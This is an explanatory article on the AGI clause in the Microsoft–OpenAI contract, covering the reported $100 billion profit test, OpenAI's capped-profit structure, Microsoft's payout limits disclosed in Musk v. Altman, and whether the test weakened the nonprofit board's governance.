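# The $100 billion profit definition of AGI in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

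## What was the AGI clause, and why did OpenAI want it?

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had defined artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to match or surpass people at most kinds of work, in terms of profit. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, according to the passage quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). The threshold mattered because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI.

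The contract terms behind that cut-off are known as the AGI clause. They date from Microsoft's first investment in 2019 and lapsed in April 2026. In 2019, OpenAI was a research laboratory of around 100 people with no commercial products. Its reasons for putting the clause in its biggest deal go back to its beginnings as a charity.

### A nonprofit short of money

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of AI researchers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its articles of incorporation, summarized in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), include the line "The corporation is not organized for the private gain of any person." The articles became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission. In another exhibit, a June 2015 email to Musk, Altman outlined an early governance plan in which a foundation would own the technology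 and five people would decide how to use it when the proper use was not obvious.

OpenAI's co-founders soon disagreed bitterly about who those people should be. In September 2017, during talks about adding a for-profit company, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that the structure under discussion gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship." Musk left the board in February 2018.

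Two months later OpenAI published a charter, a short statement of the principles it meant to follow. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." It also declared that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty was to humanity, and promised to avoid uses of AI that would harm people or "unduly concentrate power." The definition concerns how well a system performs work, not whether it is conscious or thinks as people do. Counting tasks, occupations or wages could give different answers about what qualifies as "most" work, and the charter specifies no measure, threshold or judge, though this is not a serious flaw in a mission statement.

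Meanwhile the charity was running short of money. Its backers had pledged $1 billion, but by OpenAI's account only about $130 million arrived, The Economist reported in *Non-profit motives* (2023). Computing and staff were both expensive. According to Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, computing for one project, a team of AI players for the video game Dota 2, cost millions of dollars, and Sutskever alone earned more than $1.9 million in 2016. In December 2018 Musk, by then outside OpenAI, advised that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it."

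### The capped-profit company

In March 2019, OpenAI created a new company called OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could hold stakes in it, but each holder's total return was capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected lower multiples in later rounds.

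Suppose an investor put $10 million into that first round. The most the investor could ever receive was $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits came to $300 million over the years, the investor kept all of it and the cap made no difference. If the share came to $5 billion, the investor kept $1 billion and the other $4 billion went to the nonprofit. The cap therefore did nothing unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable ventures in history, which is roughly what its founders expected of a company that built AGI. They wrote of creating "orders of magnitude more value" than they would owe to investors and staff. (The ceiling was also less fixed than it looked. The Economist noted a later rule change under which it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, enough to double it in about four years.)

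According to a lawyer's video deposition played at the Musk trial, the nonprofit contributed assets to the new company and received in return a partner's stake and the "residual interest," the claim on whatever remained after everyone else had reached their limits (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

The nonprofit's board also controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors signed papers with a warning in a large purple box at the top, accepting that the charter came first even if they lost their whole stake. A draft term sheet from August 2018 advised them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation," since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

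This arrangement lasted until October 2025, when the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.

### Microsoft's first billion

On July 22, 2019, four months after the new company appeared, Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in it. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and the two companies agreed to build AI supercomputers together on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Some of the cash would thus return to Microsoft as payment for computing.

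In OpenAI's announcement, Brockman explained that the obvious way to cover costs was to build a product, but that this would mean changing the laboratory's focus. "Instead, we intend to license some of our pre-AGI technologies," OpenAI (2019) wrote, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for bringing them to market. The term "pre-AGI" expresses the AGI clause, since Microsoft's license would cover what OpenAI made on the way to AGI but not AGI itself. Yet in the joint press release, Microsoft (2019) presented the partnership as a way to "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence," so it was helping to pay for technology that its license excluded.

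Brockman also told Kahn that week that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular system, and that it would withhold even a pre-AGI system if licensing it ran against the mission. If OpenAI had kept and used that option, the AGI clause would have been only a second safeguard. In practice, Microsoft gained broad access to OpenAI's models. By 2020 it had an exclusive license to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, and trade press accounts from late 2024 describe its access as unfettered.

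Kahn also reported that Microsoft was not part of the first investment round and that OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's cap. Multiplying Microsoft's $1 billion investment by 100 is therefore not a reliable way to explain the later $100 billion figure.

### The terms

The contract stayed private for almost seven years, until it became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman. In the 36-page document, the companies defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (Hayden Field, *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, The Verge, 2026).

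That is the charter definition with one change, from "systems" to "a system." Read strictly, the singular would exclude a collection of specialized programs that together beat people at most work if none did so alone. There is no sign that either side intended this, and OpenAI was loose with its wording at the time. In March 2019, Brockman and Sutskever wrote of "automated systems" in *The OpenAI Mission*. The July announcement of the Microsoft deal instead described a system that masters more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. Such a system could still be worse than people at most paid work, much of which is physical.

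"The board determines when we've attained AGI," OpenAI wrote on the web page describing its structure, as quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. This was the nonprofit's board, which had legal duties to the nonprofit, not to investors. OpenAI didn't describe any appeal process or outside referee.

Accounts differ widely on what Microsoft would lose. OpenAI's page described an AGI system as "excluded from IP licenses" (intellectual property, here the models and the know-how behind them) and other commercial terms with Microsoft. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* makes a stronger claim, that Microsoft's existing licenses and commercial terms end once the board declares AGI. Willison likewise describes Microsoft's rights as becoming "null and void," while Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits,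 Not Intelligence* calls the clause an escape hatch that let OpenAI stop supplying its models.

If the board had declared a new model to be AGI in 2024, OpenAI's wording would have barred Microsoft from using that model but let it keep the older ones already in its products. Under the journalists' stronger version, Microsoft would have lost those too and had to rebuild a good part of its software business. OpenAI's narrower wording deserves more weight for the original deal, because OpenAI was a party to the contract and the journalists were summarizing. Even the narrower version would have hurt Microsoft, though, because older models lose their value quickly in this industry.

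### Control as well as money

The AGI clause kept AGI out of Microsoft's license. The profit cap limited Microsoft's return and directed any surplus to the nonprofit, but it didn't restrict how Microsoft could use the technology. Without the clause, if OpenAI had built AGI, Microsoft would have held a license to the most powerful technology in the world and could have deployed it as its managers and shareholders preferred. The nonprofit would have been rich, but it would have lost exclusive control over the technology it existed to look after.

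In the 2017 emails, Brockman and Sutskever had refused to let Musk end up with sole control of AGI, and a commercial partner with an unlimited license would have raised a similar problem. Altman explained the purpose in October 2022, when Musk complained by text message about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation. Altman replied that he had seen no alternative to the capped-profit structure that would raise enough capital and still preserve a way to "give the AGI to humanity." The following May, Musk wrote that he feared Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI."

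The finance columnist Matt Levine wrote a joking hypothetical in 2023, quoted by Willison, that fairly summarizes the paperwork. In it, OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, and its board pays the investors their capped return and goes back to working for humanity. The investors object, but they have no legal recourse because they agreed to these terms.

### What the clause left alone

The definition concerns how well and how independently a system works, so the clause was still not a safety measure in the ordinary sense. A dangerous system might or might not meet the definition. One that was superb at breaking into computers but mediocre at everything else, for instance, would fall short of it. Microsoft's license would have covered that system unless OpenAI used the discretion Brockman had described.

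The clause divided rights between the two companies but did not limit what either could build. After declaring AGI, OpenAI could have gone on training larger models and selling access to them. Its promise about slowing down was in its charter, which said that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with the project and start assisting it. When it created OpenAI LP, the company added that it was willing to merge with such a project.

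Microsoft's investment came with approval rights over OpenAI's "Major Decisions," including changes to its structure, payouts to partners, and any merger, according to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that GeekWire found among the court filings. Approval required a majority of the outside partners, weighted by how much each had invested, and Microsoft had invested 85% of the money. GeekWire's examples don't include a declaration of AGI, so that power seems to have stayed with the board, but a merger for the sake of safety would apparently have needed Microsoft's consent.

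The board was supposed to notice when AGI arrived, so its power also depended on the directors knowing what the company had made. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of it from screenshots on social media. Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed." ChatGPT was not AGI, and Altman described the release as a research preview of existing technology.

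### Why Microsoft agreed

Microsoft's leaders had more immediate concerns in 2019 than AGI. In June, Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" after comparing Microsoft's ability to train AI models with Google's. Gates wanted Microsoft to build AI in-house, but Nadella and Scott thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives, and they prevailed.

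Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in July 2019 that the profit cap was larger than 90% of public companies, adding, "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic." She expected most of the money to come from Azure revenue, which was not capped.

Microsoft probably thought it was giving up little by accepting the AGI clause, though this is partly inference, because the emails that GeekWire quotes are about Google, the cap and the cloud. Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and reported in early 2018 that he "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI." If AGI was decades away or would never come, a license to everything short of AGI would cover everything Microsoft could hope to sell.

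By January 2023, ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months of its release, and Microsoft was investing a further $10 billion. The 2019 contract still included no way to measure whether a system had become AGI, and OpenAI's board, on which Microsoft had no seat, would still make that decision.

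## What did the $100 billion test say, and where did the figure come from?

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote parts of their contract in January 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion, and kept the new terms private. The Information's December 2024 story about the profit condition relied on documents OpenAI had sent to its investors, not on the agreement itself. According to the passage Willison reproduces, the condition is met by systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, could ever receive. The documents put that maximum at about $100 billion.

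Retellings often left out parts of that sentence. The profit caps limited each investor's total return, and the $100 billion is a sum of those totals, but one common version mistakenly says OpenAI had to make $100 billion a year.

Other readers wrongly assumed that OpenAI had to earn the money first. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reasoned that the threshold could be many years away, because OpenAI expected no annual profit before 2029. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Talks Deeper Tech Collaboration as OpenAI Eyes Google, Oracle Backing* likewise treats $100 billion in cumulative investor profits as a milestone for OpenAI to hit. But the word "ability" suggests otherwise, and The Information reported in a 2025 follow-up that the AI did not have to produce the profits for the clause to take effect, according to a summary in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly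 barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. Landymore gives the same account in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*. OpenAI could therefore have passed the test while losing money, if it could show that its system would earn enough later.

Showing that a system could earn $100 billion in profit would have required a forecast of prices, customers, running costs and competition, and the press accounts mention no time limit for earning it. Suppose OpenAI expected a system to earn $10 billion in profit a year. It would reach $100 billion in ten years, but only half that in five. AI models rarely stay competitive for close to ten years, so Microsoft and OpenAI could have agreed on every fact about the system and still disagreed about whether it passed. The Decoder reported that Microsoft had to approve the method for deciding whether a system passed. This gave Microsoft influence over the part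 of the test most likely to determine the result.

The figure came from the payout limits in OpenAI's investment contracts, not from any measure of intelligence. If the investors had accepted limits half as high, the threshold would have been about $50 billion. A specialized program might have passed the test by dominating one very lucrative market. OpenAI might have missed the threshold even with a system better than people at nearly everything, if several competitors sold equally good ones and drove the price down.

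### Where the profit test sat in the clause

In July 2025, the technology magazine WIRED published the fullest account of the clause, based on its own sources, who described three parts. First, OpenAI's board could declare that the company had reached AGI under the charter definition, and Microsoft could contest this only by suing. Second, the board could find that OpenAI had reached "sufficient AGI," which is the profit test. That finding required Microsoft's agreement, which Microsoft could not unreasonably withhold. Third, Microsoft could not itself pursue AGI.

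The profit test thus supplemented the charter definition. If the board declared AGI under the charter definition, Microsoft would have had to persuade a court to undo the decision. For "sufficient AGI," however, the board needed Microsoft's agreement, and if Microsoft refused, OpenAI would have had to show that the refusal was unreasonable. It would presumably have been reasonable for Microsoft to object that a sales forecast was implausible, but not that it would lose money.

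The consequences also seem to have differed. The Decoder and Landymore both write that a finding of "sufficient AGI" would end Microsoft's exclusive rights, and Landymore adds that OpenAI could then sell its products through other cloud companies. Microsoft could have gone on offering OpenAI's models, but Amazon and Google could have offered them as well. The consequence they describe for a declaration of AGI by the board is harsher, because Microsoft would be cut off from OpenAI's technology or its future products.

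This does not quite match the December 2024 story. If OpenAI reached AGI "only when" it had sufficiently profitable systems, then any declaration required passing the profit test, and a system that outperformed people at most work could still have fallen short. The Decoder read it this way at the time, as the charter definition with a profit requirement added. In the 2025 accounts, the board makes two separate findings. This later version is more likely to be right, because it is more detailed and the investor documents may have condensed the contract. The difference matters for judging how much power the board had left, but none of these accounts quotes the 2023 provision itself.

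Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that the ban on Microsoft pursuing AGI ran until 2030. The accounts do not include OpenAI's reasons for the ban, but without it, Microsoft could have used what it learned from OpenAI to build AGI on its own, making the rest of the clause pointless.

They also don't record which company proposed the profit test. Microsoft had the more obvious motive. Landymore cites Wall Street Journal sources who said some Microsoft executives had never wanted the original clause and considered it "arbitrary and unenforceable." A dollar figure would have answered part of that complaint, and Microsoft was the company investing $10 billion in 2023.

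### Microsoft's $92 billion

OpenAI kept the limit on Microsoft's returns private in 2019, but Musk's lawsuit has made it public. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers listed the terms of each investment among the undisputed facts of the case in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, 2026).

| Microsoft's investment | Amount | Most it could receive | Multiple |
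|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7 |

Microsoft's multiple was therefore never close to the multiple of 100 that OpenAI allowed its first-round investors. In July 2019, when Amy Hood made her remark about the size of the profit cap, Microsoft's limit was $20 billion. By early 2023 it was more than $80 billion.

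The contracts call an investor's total payout its target redemption amount. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the $92 billion figure to the company's board in a January 2023 memo. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Satya Nadella about the memo in court on May 11, 2026. GeekWire described the figure as a projected return, and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) described it as a goal. According to the judge's order, Microsoft had the right to redeem "up to" each amount, so the $92 billion was a ceiling, regardless of how much Microsoft hoped to make.

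The ceiling was also due to rise by 20% every year from 2025, according to a footnote in Smith's memo. Molo pointed out that this would more than double the $92 billion in under four years. Four increases would multiply it by about 2.07, to about $191 billion. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, also mentions adjustments for inflation, which would raise it further.

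The order suggests a smaller number. It mentions the 20% increase only in describing the 2023 investment, which had a $60 billion limit. If the $32 billion from the two earlier investments stayed fixed, the total after four increases would be about $156 billion. A court order is normally a better source than a reporter's account of cross-examination, but here the judge was summarizing one deal in one sentence and did not address whether the companies had also changed the older terms. The Economist had earlier described the 20% rise as a change to the cap in general. Either figure could therefore be correct.

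The increases had little time to accumulate because OpenAI replaced the capped-profit structure in October 2025. If the first increase took effect in January 2025, Microsoft's limit was between $104 billion and $110 billion when the structure ended. The Information reported in a follow-up that year that the sum was above $92 billion by then, which suggests that the profit test rose with the payouts. If so, a system that barely passed in December 2024 could have failed a month later without becoming less capable.

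Nadella confirmed the $92 billion figure when Molo asked about it, and told him he should also write down "zero" or "negative." He said Microsoft had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams and had spent heavily on top of the $13 billion. This is a fair answer to the charge that the return was excessive for such a risky investment. Molo didn't ask why the same number should have determined when OpenAI had built AGI, and Nadella's answer doesn't explain it.

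### The other $183 billion

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay Microsoft and the many other holders their target redemption amounts. Microsoft's share was $92 billion, a third of the total. The nonprofit's was $6.08 billion, or 2.2%, as Luciano-Adams reported. The remaining $177 billion or so belonged to the other holders.

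The agreement valued the intellectual property the nonprofit contributed at $60.8 million, and the nonprofit's $6.08 billion was exactly 100 times that amount. This multiple was far better than Microsoft's, and the nonprofit's share was small because of the low valuation. OpenAI's representative testified that the nonprofit had handed over "substantially all" of its intellectual property, along with all its employees. Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution was really 15 times more important than the charity's. "If it was, maybe they should have just done this without the nonprofit," he said.

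The 2.2% applies only to the first $275 billion of profit, and the nonprofit was also entitled to everything above that. If OpenAI had eventually made $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received its $6.08 billion plus the remaining $725 billion, or about 73% of the total. If OpenAI had made $275 billion, still an extraordinary success, the nonprofit would have received only 2.2%. Its share would therefore have been large only if profits went far above $275 billion, and Schizer's stronger point was that the annual increases made this less likely. If the increases applied to every holder, four annual increases would have raised the threshold for the nonprofit's surplus from $275 billion to about $570 billion.

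(There is an oddity in the earlier figures. The judge's order, citing OpenAI's deposition, puts the company's total cap in 2019 at "north of $250 billion." Microsoft's later investments added $72 billion in payout rights, which should have taken the total well past $275 billion. Perhaps the witness was describing a later total, or some other holders' limits came down.)

### Why $100 billion, then?

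The sources do not reconcile $100 billion with $275 billion. If the profit test had covered the payouts to all holders, the threshold would have been nearly three times the figure The Information reported.

The simplest explanation is that the $100 billion is Microsoft's $92 billion, rounded up. Both summaries of The Information's 2025 follow-up give $92 billion when they explain "sufficient AGI." But the original story refers to the earliest investors "including Microsoft," which implies that the total also covered other investors.

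A rough calculation makes this reading plausible too. Microsoft accounted for 85% of outside investment in 2019. If that share was its first $1 billion, everyone else had put in about $176 million and could have received $17.6 billion at 100 times their money. Adding Microsoft's $92 billion gives about $110 billion, which is close to "about $100 billion". The difference from $275 billion would then be payouts to later investors, employees and the nonprofit. No document or witness in the coverage of the trial confirms this reading.

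The trial evidence supports the amounts reported by The Information. Its $92 billion figure appeared in the press in 2025 and then in the judge's order and Smith's memo. The order lists these payout rights without connecting them to AGI, so the evidence for the profit test still comes from The Information's account of the investor documents and from unnamed sources who spoke to WIRED and others.

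### Did Microsoft already have rights to AGI?

Two reports of Nadella's testimony contradict each other on when Microsoft's deal with OpenAI began to cover AGI. In Luciano-Adams's account, Molo pointed out that the 2023 agreement had expanded Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology to include AGI. Piedmont Exedra, covering the same day in court, reported that Microsoft's initial agreements gave it no interest in technology developed after AGI and that the 2025 restructuring added one.

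Microsoft's rights grew quickly, according to the judge's order. In 2019 it received an exclusive license to commercialize one OpenAI model for one year. It gained broader commercial rights in 2021 and "expanded intellectual property rights" in 2023, but the order doesn't specify whether those extended to AGI. The 2023 deal also let Microsoft place 20 of its engineers inside OpenAI, so it would have kept a lot of practical knowledge even if its license had ended.

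Other evidence favors 2025 as the year Microsoft secured access after AGI. When the companies announced their new agreement that October, they wrote that Microsoft "continues to have exclusive IP rights" until AGI, in a passage Willison quotes. An Ars Technica article from the same day, *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, reported that Microsoft's rights "now" included models developed after a declaration of AGI. Microsoft had spent much of 2025 withholding its approval of OpenAI's restructuring, and according to Landymore it would not approve without guaranteed access after AGI. It would have had little reason to hold out for that access if it had had it since 2023.

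Molo's remark may still have had a basis. If the profit test was a requirement for any declaration of AGI, as the December 2024 story implies, then from 2023 Microsoft's license would have covered a system that met the charter definition but could not earn enough to pass the test. A lawyer could fairly describe that as access to AGI. But Molo was arguing for Musk, and the report of his remark does not include the contract language behind it.

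Reports conflict on whether Microsoft would have lost any rights if AGI had been declared before 2030. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. But Outlook Business wrote that under the same agreement, which was due to run through 2030, Microsoft would lose rights to new technology as soon as OpenAI met either test.

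Both could be partly true if Microsoft's access lasted until 2030 and only its exclusivity ended at AGI. That would match the reported effect of "sufficient AGI," but not the several accounts in which a declaration under the charter definition ended Microsoft's access. It would also make Microsoft's long fight over the clause in 2025 look excessive, though exclusivity was very valuable to a company selling cloud services. The claim about 2030 comes from one unnamed source, and the judge's order doesn't mention it, so the question remains open.

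## Did the profit test weaken OpenAI's safety governance?

The profit test probably weakened the nonprofit board's power to keep AGI from Microsoft. The board could still delay a model, cancel it or fire the chief executive. Those are the powers directors would need if they thought a system was dangerous, so defenders can fairly argue that the AGI clause was never a safety mechanism. But a charity that exists to steer AGI toward the public good loses some control over it if a commercial partner gets the technology whatever the charity decides.

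Few critics have addressed the profit test itself, and those who attacked it were mostly technology journalists. The best-known campaign against OpenAI's 2025 restructuring was *Not For Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware by Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, several law professors and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter listed the nonprofit's ownership of AGI among six safeguards worth saving but did not mention the profit test, which The Information had reported four months earlier.

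### A sales forecast instead of a capability test

Thurrott called the definition "patently ludicrous" and suggested the companies could have openly tied their partnership to profits instead of pretending it depended on AGI. In an Ars Technica article (also online as Creative Collaboration's *What is AGI?*, 2025), Benj Edwards objected that the threshold "conflates commercial success with cognitive capability."

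They are right about the definition, but it weakens governance in a slightly different way. Directors who want to know whether a system outperforms people at most work can question the researchers, commission tests or try the system themselves. To find out whether it could earn $100 billion, they would need a forecast of sales and costs from the managers they supervise. The charter's definition also mentions economic value, but only to describe the work, regardless of who ends up with the money.

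OpenAI's best defense is that the charter's test for AGI remained in force. In WIRED's account, the board could still declare AGI under that test and leave Microsoft to sue, so the profit test did not reduce the board's authority. In The Information's original account, AGI arrived "only when" OpenAI's systems could earn enough, so the board could no longer withhold a highly capable system that fell short of the profit threshold. Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, four months after the new agreement, that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern." If The Information's account is correct, he left out the profit requirement, a major limit on that authority.

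There is also a decent case for replacing a vague standard. The charter definition has no measure, so whoever interprets it decides whether AGI has arrived, and under the 2019 contract that was the board. Rose Chan Loui, who runs a center on nonprofit law at UCLA, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, before the profit test became public, that Microsoft would always want to say that AGI had not arrived, while the nonprofit would want to say that it had, because everything after that point belonged to the nonprofit. The board could therefore have declared AGI simply to escape a contract. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) mentions reports that Microsoft feared such a premature declaration. A dollar figure offers some protection against this, but it also removes discretion that a board worried about safety would have wanted.

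### Dangerous before it is profitable

A system can become dangerous long before it makes a profit. *Not For Private Gain* quotes an early 2025 interview in which Altman said he expected serious, or potentially serious, short-term problems in cybersecurity and biology. At about that time, OpenAI forecast its first annual profit for 2029, after losses of as much as $44 billion, according to Windows Central's *A leaked document suggests OpenAI will hit AGI*.

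In the early 2025 interview, Altman also said that AGI would probably be developed during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. If both forecasts were right, AGI would arrive before OpenAI had completed a profitable year.

Losses would not have ruled out a finding of "sufficient AGI," because the test concerned the ability to earn profits rather than profits already earned. Luciano-Adams reported that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion by May 2026, and investors are unlikely to have accepted that price unless they expected total profits well above $100 billion. A board applying the test could have cited the valuation as evidence. Microsoft could have answered that the price reflected models OpenAI had yet to build, not any system it already had.

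OpenAI could have relied on a profit forecast to meet the test, so it would not have had to earn the money first. Dangerous capabilities are a harder problem because they barely affect a profit forecast. An ability to break into networks might even lower the forecast if OpenAI had to restrict who could use the model. But the charter's definition of AGI has the same weakness, so the profit test didn't create it.

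### Asking Microsoft's permission

A finding of "sufficient AGI" required Microsoft's agreement, which Microsoft could not unreasonably withhold. Commercial contracts often include this condition, and a court could have enforced it.

The value of that protection would have depended on how fast a court could act. Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024, and the verdict came 21 months later, in May 2026. A frontier model can become obsolete in that time. Presumably, the charter test would have let OpenAI withhold a new system while Microsoft sued, whereas the profit test would have let Microsoft keep its exclusive rights while OpenAI sued. Resolving even a weak objection might have taken longer than the system's commercial life.

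Thurrott thought the clause was "decidedly in Microsoft's favor" and would keep the partnership in place "basically forever." He assumed the $100 billion meant annual profits, so "forever" is too strong, but he was right that the test favored Microsoft.

### November 2023

The board's formal powers would have mattered little if it could not use them against Microsoft's wishes. The best evidence of whether it could is the week it tried to replace Altman.

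Altman had said in June 2023 that the board could fire him and that this was important. On Friday, November 17, the board fired him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, according to court exhibits reviewed by GeekWire. By Saturday evening, Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. On Sunday night, Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his staff. He later confirmed an estimate that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion.

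Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, testified that the job offers "changed the calculus for us." The offers made the employees' threats to leave more credible, which gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Chan Loui pointed out that the employees also held financial interests in the for-profit company, and that almost nobody worked for the nonprofit itself.

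By Tuesday Altman was discussing possible directors by text message with Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Nadella rejected one suggestion, and Scott answered another with "Strong strong no." That night OpenAI announced Altman's return with a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Of the directors who had fired Altman, only D'Angelo remained. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and Taylor testified in 2026 that the outgoing directors had technically appointed the new ones. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some candidates and approved others. He said he had suggested mostly general business leaders because "I didn't think the challenge was safety."

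The new board inherited the job of deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* takes the episode as a sign that OpenAI "may already have drifted substantially from its initial commitments." Declaring AGI could have hurt Microsoft far more than a change of chief executive. It is hard to see how the old board could have enforced such a declaration if OpenAI's managers, staff and main computing supplier all opposed it.

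Altman, the employees and Microsoft might not all have opposed a declaration of AGI, however. They wanted the same thing in November 2023, but a declaration could have divided them, because OpenAI's managers and staff stood to gain if the company could sell its models through Microsoft's competitors. With Altman's support, the board might have won. The AGI clause would then have been a useful bargaining tool for OpenAI, but a poor check on its business. Directors worried about safety would have most needed the power to declare AGI when management disagreed with them, and they probably could not have used it then, with or without the profit test.

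### Investors first

The $100 billion threshold equaled the most that OpenAI's earliest investors could receive, and according to The Deep View, $93 billion of that was Microsoft's. If the profit test applied to every declaration of AGI, the nonprofit would have gained sole control of AGI only once OpenAI could pay those investors in full. This seems to reverse the charter, which puts OpenAI's duty to humanity first.

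Defenders can reply that the capped-profit structure gave investors first claim on profits from the start. Nadella told the court that Microsoft "took the risks when no one else was willing" to sponsor OpenAI. Chan Loui, a critic of the restructuring, agreed with her interviewer that OpenAI would probably have become irrelevant if it had relied on donations.

This argument works for the money but not for the technology, which the original deal treated separately. That March, a Hacker News reader asked Greg Brockman why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation. He replied that it needed custom rules, and listed duty to the charter, capped returns and full nonprofit control as separate items. The profit test added a new condition by making control of AGI wait until investors' full returns were within reach.

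The wait for the profits might not have been long. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that would value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, based on the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions about what AGI would be worth and how much of that OpenAI would capture. A system worth one percent of that would comfortably pass a $100 billion test. If AGI were as valuable as OpenAI's founders expected, the profit test would have mattered only if competitors drove prices down or the system barely qualified as AGI. This is a better defense of the test than the appeal to the 2019 bargain, though it depends on very speculative numbers.

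### What the public was not told

In 2018 Altman said of OpenAI's charter, "we made this public so the public would hold us accountable to that." The charter's definition of AGI was on OpenAI's website, but for almost two years after January 2023, only Microsoft, OpenAI and OpenAI's investors had reason to know about the profit test.

Even specialists got the terms wrong. Chan Loui had studied OpenAI's structure for months when she told 80,000 Hours that Microsoft could receive 100 times its investment, and that investors might collect more than $1 trillion before the nonprofit saw any profit. Figures that later came out in court put Microsoft's maximum at about seven times its investment and the total for all investors at $275 billion. In April 2025, *Not For Private Gain*, addressed to two attorneys general, cited OpenAI's own description of its structure to say that Microsoft would have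 no right to AGI technologies. That October, Nolan still wrote that OpenAI alone had been able to decide when it reached AGI.

OpenAI had presented its structure to Congress as a reason to trust it, but lawmakers could not judge that structure properly without knowing about a test based on investors' returns. This is the most convincing criticism because it holds whichever account of the 2023 agreement is correct. OpenAI could say that companies rarely publish their contracts, and that its website was accurate if the charter test remained in force. That defense would be enough for an ordinary company, but not for one that had used its structure to seek lawmakers' trust.

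### What the Musk verdict settled

Musk's lawsuit concerned the nonprofit's position more generally. He argued that he had donated about $38 million on the condition that OpenAI remain nonprofit and open-source, that this had created a charitable trust, and that Altman and Brockman had breached that trust. He also called the profit cap "illusory," according to the January 2026 order published by FindLaw. The order describes a restructuring plan that Altman shared with Microsoft in February 2022, almost a year before the profit test. The plan aimed in part to remove the nonprofit "from formal control."

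Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters that Microsoft had essentially chosen the nonprofit's directors, and that the nonprofit no longer had any expertise in AI safety. Taylor, who now chairs the nonprofit, testified that its mission was unchanged and that outside investment made success more likely. Luciano-Adams reported testimony that the nonprofit's stake in the business was by then worth nearly $200 billion, but the value of the stake doesn't answer Toberoff's point about who controls the technology.

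The jury heard little about the dangers of AGI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred both sides from discussing them in detail, telling the court, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," The Information reported.

In May 2026, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The fraud claim had a three-year limit, so the timing depended on what Musk knew, or should have known, before August 2021. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the profit test later, in January 2023.

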